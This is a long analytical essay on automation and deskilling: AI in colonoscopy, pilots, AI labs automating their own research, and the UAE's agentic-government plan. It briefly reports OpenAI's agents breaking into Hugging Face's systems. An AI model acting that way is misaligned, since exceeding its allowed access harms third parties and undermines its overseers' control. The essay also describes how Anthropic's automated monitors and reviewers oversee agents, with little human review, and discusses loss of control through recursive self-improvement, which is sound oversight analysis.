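Hospitals judge doctors who perform colonoscopies by their adenoma detection rate, the share of these procedures in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. A doctor who finds an adenoma or cancer in 50 of her 200 patients has a rate of 25%, the minimum that European specialists recommend. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

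Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

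| Period | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. With the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

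### What else changed that winter

As with the before-and-after study of Kentucky's bail law, other changes could explain part of the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening program. The clinics filled the open appointments from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways their files did not record. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

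If AI helps doctors find adenomas, the detection rate with AI on should have been higher than 28.4%. It was lower, although the difference could be due to chance. Deskilling could explain the lower rate, because the software can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view. An influx of patients with fewer adenomas could also explain it.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the drop.

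Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They kept practising, doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and it seems unlikely that people with 28 years' experience forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while AI was helping. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the intestine's lining. The distinction matters to a hospital that wants to stop using AI, because doctors can start paying attention again much faster than they can relearn a skill.

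### AI helps while it is on

The evidence that AI raises detection is stronger, because it comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 such trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* covers an analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55%.

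Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and few tiny adenomas become cancer. According to another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI also remove 11% to 39% more harmless growths, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

The Polish results raise a further doubt about these trials. In many of them, the same doctors worked with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI makes doctors less careful when it is off, the trials compare AI with worse-than-usual practice and exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, AI looked useful compared with the 22.4% detection rate without it in the same months, but not compared with the 28.4% rate in the months before it was introduced.

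### Taking the software away again

The Polish study did not test whether the doctors recovered their skills, partly because the mix of patients had changed, according to *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because a doctor can record that without waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

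| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it every few days. Both results could be right if the effect is temporary.

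The trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software. All the doctors also gained experience over those three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

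A critical letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that boxes around trivial growths distract doctors from dangerous ones. But invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, and the hospital did not assign patients at random, so it seems at least as likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI.

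Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics in December 2025. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. The studies so far make a temporary drop in vigilance plausible, but none shows that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find adenomas.

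### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated factories and cockpits in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), long before hospitals had AI. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Systems tend to fail in unusual situations, which require more skill than routine work. The operator therefore has to step in when the task is hardest, after losing most of the practice that would have prepared her. The dealers who had to trade by hand during the Flash Crash were in roughly this position.

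The operator may also notice the problem late. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. She added that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from years of manual work, which their successors will lack. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they fail too rarely to give operators much practice.

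A colonoscopy fits this description only in part. The doctor steers the camera herself in every examination, and nothing dramatic happens if the software misses a growth. But the Polish doctors clearly belong to the first generation, with decades of unaided work behind them. There is little evidence about the next generation. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study included only six doctors.

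### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a better match, since the autopilot flies most of the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

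Manual skills decline too, though perhaps more slowly. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The crew never recognised what had happened, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

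The American aviation regulator advised airlines in 2013, and again in 2017, to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, for example when they have little else to do. Airlines could ignore this advice.

European regulators have been firmer about keeping a second pilot at the controls. Manufacturers had hoped to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other slept. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded, from research it had commissioned, that nobody could yet show that this would be as safe in today's cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and nobody would check her work. Her colleague might also have to take over within seconds of waking up, an extreme version of the problem Bainbridge described. The agency left open whether more advanced cockpits could change its conclusion.

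### A model of skill and dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when delegation makes people dependent. In their model, *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of their work that they delegate. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The part of the equation before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − *D*, and they learn slowly when they know almost nothing or have little left to learn. The speed of learning is α, and ε, set to 0.01, allows a complete beginner to start. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, which has its own speed, β, and increases with delegation.

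If people learn and forget equally fast, their skill drops more steeply as they delegate more. It settles at about 0.67 when they delegate a quarter of their work, at 0.51 when they delegate a third, and at less than 0.10 when they delegate half.

A second equation determines how much people delegate. They delegate more as long as the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and they do so faster if the people around them delegate too. Their skill then falls, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate even more. In simulations of 100 people, a more capable AI left people less skilled. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. Park and colleagues call the steepest part of this drop, at around 0.85, a critical threshold.

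Park and colleagues warn that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting in their model but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The rates are uncertain too. They took one from the Polish study, treating its drop as a 21% loss of skill over 12 weeks, or about 2% a week. At that rate, doctors would lose almost two-thirds of their skill in a year, yet the Japanese doctors worked alongside AI for three years with no measurable decline.

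The paper also claims that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. But under its own equation, if people stopped delegating completely, their skill would rise from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. Under full delegation, skill falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 4.6/β. So if people learn as fast as they forget (α = β), getting halfway back takes about as long as the loss did.

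In the model, people stay dependent mostly because the AI is better than they are, so they keep choosing it. If an institution could make everyone stop using it, they would regain the skill about as fast as beginners learn it. But beginners need teachers, and a profession that had delegated for a generation might have none left. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a company that stopped using AI would also probably lose its customers before its staff regained the skill.

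### What practice costs and who would pay

The obvious way to protect skill is to make people work without AI some of the time. In the simulations with *K* at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks unaided raised their skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. Park and colleagues describe the 20% result as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill.

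van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off, either with patients or in simulations, and to track each doctor's results with and without AI separately. The Polish clinics already had AI-free days, so if their doctors did lose skill, working unaided almost half of the time was not enough to prevent it. Testing may help more. A doctor who knows that her clinic will look at her unaided detection rate has a reason to keep searching the screen on days when no box appears.

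When doctors practice without AI on real patients, they miss some adenomas they would have found with it. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, AI raises its detection rate by the 8.1 points found in trials, and the clinic switches the AI off one day in five. In those 200 examinations, doctors would miss adenomas in about 16 patients that they would have found with AI. To offset this, the practice would have to raise detection in the other 800 examinations by about 2 points. That is possible, because a doctor who searches well shows the software more of the colon, but nobody has measured whether it happens. If AI adds only 2.9 points, the difference between days with and without AI in Poland, doctors would miss adenomas in about six patients, and practice would need to add only 0.7 points.

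The six or sixteen patients would get little from the arrangement, and some would presumably refuse if asked. Using recorded examinations would avoid this problem. A doctor could watch 50 videos a year without AI and mark the growths she sees, and the clinic would pay only for her time. This would test how well she spots growths, but not how well she steers the camera.

A clinic has little financial reason to pay even that much. It earns money by examining patients, and a missed adenoma may not turn into cancer for ten years, by which time the patient may be at another hospital. A national health service or a long-term insurer has a better reason, because it will pay for the cancer treatment. Doctors have their own reason, since 77% of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). They can practise in their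 own time, but they usually can't decide when the clinic switches its software off.

Airlines do pay for practice, because regulators require pilots to pass regular simulator tests. Every competitor bears the same cost, so no airline loses passengers by testing its pilots. Crashes also become public, which missed adenomas rarely do. A medical regulator could likewise remove the competitive problem by requiring every clinic that uses AI to report its doctors' detection rates without it.

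For now, hospitals could take this task back from AI quite easily. The Norwegian hospitals removed the software and their doctors carried on. It will be harder once most doctors have never worked without it. Measuring doctors' unaided detection rate every year would show how much harder, and RAND recommends this kind of check on reversibility. Engineers who review code written by AI face the same risk to their skills, but their profession has no agreed measure like the detection rate for spotting a decline.

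## AI laboratories that hand research and coding to AI

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to build their next AI systems. Both companies warn that people could lose control of this work through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely, but it still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Engineers at AI companies write the software themselves and choose every day how much to leave to it, unlike the Dutch grant officials, who had little say in the software that replaced them.

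### Who writes the code

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2026 he put the share at 75%. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits.

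Both companies report these figures themselves, and both sell AI coding tools. The figures also depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's 80% covers only lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders' figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experiments. In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI already wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the share across the whole company was more like 50%.

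Even an accurate count of the lines Claude wrote is a poor measure of who is in control. An engineer who specifies what a program must do and tests whether it does still makes the important decisions, even if Claude wrote every line. Another engineer might ask Claude for a fix and merge it without checking, and the count would be the same.

### What "leads" leaves to people

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tries to measure how work is divided between people and AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at this level.

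According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so these figures may miss work that people didn't write about.

At AL4, people only choose the task, word the request and supervise, and the supervision is thin. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, while the loan officer saw 25 of 200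 applications, or one in eight. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, but for the company as a whole, software decides which flagged transcripts people read.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its research staff worked. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to train or release a model.

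An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how long people might keep the job of judging. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, compared each answer with the researcher's. It rated the answers of the best November 2025 model better 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who let Claude choose every step would therefore correct some of her mistakes but spoil many of her good decisions, and she would not know beforehand which she was doing.

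### When code outgrows its reviewers

Software companies normally have a second engineer read a change before they merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check when output rose quickly at a mid-sized software company, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

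The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after she began using it, and subtracted the change among developers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use, although other methods found smaller and less certain effects. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

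The total volume to review grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to read, and the company used software to handle the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
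| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such pull requests grew roughly ninefold. To restore the old share with human comments, people would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now, and the company would have to find the time for that work.

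Whether the code got worse is less clear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers did not open more pull requests for bug fixes than for new features. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and the study by He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

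Nobody at the company seems to have set out to remove people from code review. The officer asked for more output, reviewers fell behind, and late in the study the company began to let software approve some changes by itself. The officer was counting merged pull requests, which reflected the added output but not the strain on review. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for human review and decide in advance which changes can go without it.

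### People as the bottleneck

Anthropic reports the same pressure. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them. A Claude model that checks code written by Claude may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

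In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in sessions with staff could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal study that Anthropic published in October. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that waiting happens only because people are away from their desks. But an agent that never waited could do up to five times as much in the same session, so a company has a lot to gain by asking for fewer approvals.

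The engineers feel the change too. One told Anthropic that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

Future reviewers may have less experience to draw on. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company was growing and reorganising at the same time, so AI may not be the only reason. But if other companies do the same, the profession will train fewer people who can tell when Claude's code is wrong.

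### Faster, but not yet running away

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *s* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

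times faster. For a researcher who spends half her time coding, an eightfold speed-up in coding makes her whole job about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time at all, she would still only double her pace, because she would have to think, wait for experiments and talk to colleagues as before.

Thomas Kwa works at METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code implies more than twice the output per researcher, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

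Anthropic's own assessments had not found that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

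METR then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a better estimate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the resulting estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is less than double, but the range is too wide to rule out a doubling. Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

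This is the best outside estimate so far, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

AI progress would become a runaway process only if each improvement kept bringing the next one sooner, even though the remaining problems are presumably harder and experiments still need computing power. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, with some signs that independent work by AI could soon matter more. The evidence is consistent with a strong acceleration that people still direct, but it cannot show how long they will continue to direct it.

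### Stopping alone and stopping together

Some people in the AI industry have objected, including senior figures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic thereby lost an employee who had doubts, as Kungsbacka did when caseworkers left.

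Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Its title echoed a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the replies in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators.

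In June, Anthropic had said that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and each could verify that the rest had stopped. It argued that a company which paused alone would mainly change who was in front. A cynic could point out that this position commits Anthropic to very little, and that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Its argument against pausing alone is still sound if the lead would pass to someone less careful. Anthropic is also right that verification would be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

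Yet companies did pause some training on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

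So a laboratory will sometimes pause even if its rivals do not. But these pauses followed alarming behaviour by the companies' own systems, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to fix them. In the invented example of the firm and its rival, the harm to the company corresponds to the 4 that the firm loses through its own errors. The harm that Amodei wants a slowdown to prevent would fall mostly on people outside the company. A pause of a few weeks is also a one-off loss, which even the sceptic's team in the two-team model could survive.

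OpenAI's records show that a partial pause may slow research only a little. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. The restriction probably still reduced the danger, since those models were less capable. But any agreement to slow research down would have to specify what companies may do with the chips this frees up.

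On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may train its next model. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Altman said OpenAI would match, may matter more, because it shows that one company can commit first and get a rival to follow, at least when the first company gives up little by doing so.

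Rivals have therefore coordinated on inspection, but hardly at all on speed. Stock exchanges had the same difficulty, but the SEC could impose price bands on all of them at once. No regulator has that power over AI laboratories in several countries, and the American president does not want it. If a leading company held back a safe and profitable model because its competitors had agreed to hold back theirs, that would be better evidence of coordination. Instead, in October, the month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as it had before the previous autumn.

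## The UAE's plan to run half of government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the UAE announced that it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who wanted agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He called AI an "executive partner" and said models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister and the president's brother, oversees the project.

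Dutch and Swedish agencies automated one benefit at a time over decades, while the UAE has set a single target for its whole federal government to meet by spring 2028.

### What ministers gain by going fast

During those two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well they adopt the new systems, how quickly they implement them and how well they master AI tools. This gives officials a reason to hand decisions to agents even when doing so neither cuts costs nor improves the decisions, because delegating is itself part of what the prime minister will judge ministers on.

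Suppose a ministry handles 100,000 permit applications a year and its staff get 1% of them wrong. It could start using an agent now, with an error rate of 4%, or first spend six months getting that rate down to 1%. Starting now would put the minister six months ahead of her colleagues, but the ministry would make about 2,000 wrong decisions in that time instead of 500.

A minister would have a reason to wait if her assessment also counted errors. But Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a May 2026 framework that lets a team in each ministry, headed by the minister, set its own targets and indicators. She therefore helps choose how her own ministry's progress is measured.

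The cabinet approved a fuller strategy on 25 November. It aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%", according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). None of the announced targets counts successful appeals. Only the 90% target mentions accuracy, and it has no starting figure. If an agency gets 95% of its decisions right today, its accuracy can rise by only five percentage points. Perhaps the government means to cut errors by 90%, which would take that agency from one error in 20 decisions to one in 200. To know whether it had succeeded, the government would need to know its present error rate. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency learned its error rate for parental benefit only by rechecking 1,000 cases.

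Officials talk about satisfaction as well as speed. In November Sheikh Mohammed told government employees that "the true measure of success lies in people's satisfaction and quality of life", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026). Satisfaction with the government's priority digital services stood at 92%, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it is a poor measure of whether decisions are correct. Someone who receives a permit by mistake will probably be satisfied, and the remaining 8% could include everyone the system wrongly refused.

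If the target is measured by the number of services, ministries can also reach it by starting with the easy ones. Dubai's electricity and water authority, which belongs to the emirate, not the federal government, says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on the same system for matching payments to accounts. Ministries that count this way could announce a great transformation while delegating very little, which may be the best outcome for residents. The pressure to meet the target is more dangerous in a ministry with few easy services.

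### Renewing a licence, advising a minister

A 30 October overview by WAM (2026) separates services that already complete transactions from those still in development. Most of the working examples come from individual emirates, which have their own governments.

| Service | Government | Status by late November 2026 | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMM AutoGov | Abu Dhabi | Running | Renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically |
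| Trade licence renewal | Ajman | First renewal announced in July | Alerts the owner, arranges a new tenancy contract if necessary and renews the licence |
| Electricity and water | Dubai | 16 of 21 services converted, by the utility's own count | Activates supply, responds to technical reports and matches payments |
| Mahboub | Dubai | New version developed | Takes payment for traffic fines and renews vehicle registrations |
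| Cabinet AI Advisor | Federal | Unveiled in September | Analyses proposals and recommends decisions to ministers |
| Mira | Federal | Public launch due in March 2027 | Submits residents' applications and follows them up |

The federal government has also announced assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. It mainly trained staff and assessed which services to convert during the first phase of its plan, which it reviewed in September.

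Most of the services now running involve little discretion. For example, an agent checks whether a shopkeeper in Ajman has a valid tenancy contract and has paid the fee. The Dutch student grants computer applied rules of this kind in the 1980s. An agent can also talk to the shopkeeper in ordinary language and deal with two departments for him, which saves him time without taking a difficult judgment away from anyone.

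Mira, the best-known federal product, is designed for similar work. Residents will tell it what they need, and it will find the right service, fill in the application and track it. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) summarises an official guide, which says that Mira will not make payments without the user's approval and that "the decision and approval remain with the user". But the user decides only whether to apply, not whether a permit is granted. On the second decision, the guide mentions only that some procedures may need the relevant government body to step in.

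Even the decision to apply for a service may become a formality. The government's head of services said Mira will know which service a customer needs and apply "on their behalf proactively", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026). Residents who have confirmed many correct renewals will probably not read the next one closely.

Tax auditing and procurement leave much more room for judgment, because somebody has to decide which companies to investigate and which bid is best. The Dutch student finance agency's risk score showed how unfair such a selection can be, even when officials make the final accusation. The announcements do not make clear how much of this work the UAE's assistants do.

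The Cabinet AI Advisor covers the most important subjects, although formally it only advises. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and draft laws, estimate their effects, look at what other countries do and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Ministers can reject the recommendation, but they may know little about options the assistants left out. RAND warns about this kind of agenda control. A minister whose own assessment depends on embracing AI also has a reason not to overrule it repeatedly.

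### "Autonomous" in April, "supported" in November

The main target in the November strategy no longer includes autonomous decision-making. The target is now to move half of government operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) suggests even less autonomy, calling the technology "assistive AI".

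That last phrase may only be a matter of translation. The usual Arabic term for agentic AI in UAE announcements literally means "assistive AI", and Al Ittihad's article on a university training agreement, *حكومة الإمارات تعلن عن شراكة معرفية إستراتيجية*, puts "Agentic AI" in brackets after it. "Supported by" is a more substantial change, but officials have not consistently lowered their ambitions. In September, WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) quoted Sheikh Mansour as wanting agents "to shape policies and decisions". Two days after the cabinet approved the strategy, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still described the aim as an active role for AI in decision-making.

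The softer wording makes the target easier to reach. If a clerk decides every case herself but asks a chatbot to summarise the file, AI supports the service without running it. The government could therefore reach 50% with hardly any autonomous decisions or with a great many. To show which, it would have to publish whether the software in each service advises an official, decides unless the official objects, or decides alone.

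### Seventeen suppliers on one platform

The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It gives them access to commercial models and to open models on state-controlled servers. Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* lists the first 17 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, the Canadian AI company Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

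With several suppliers, a ministry can replace a bad model without rebuilding everything, so the government should not have to depend on any one company. The suppliers are less independent than their number suggests, since Presight and Core42 both belong to the G42 group. Even if a ministry can change suppliers, it can return a decision to people only if it has staff who still know how to make it.

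The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, but not to work without them. On 27 November it named nine companies that will help with the training (WAM, 2026), seven of which are also FedAI partners. This is understandable, since companies know their own products best, but officials will learn about the technology from firms that benefit when the government uses more of it.

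### The control tower and the red line

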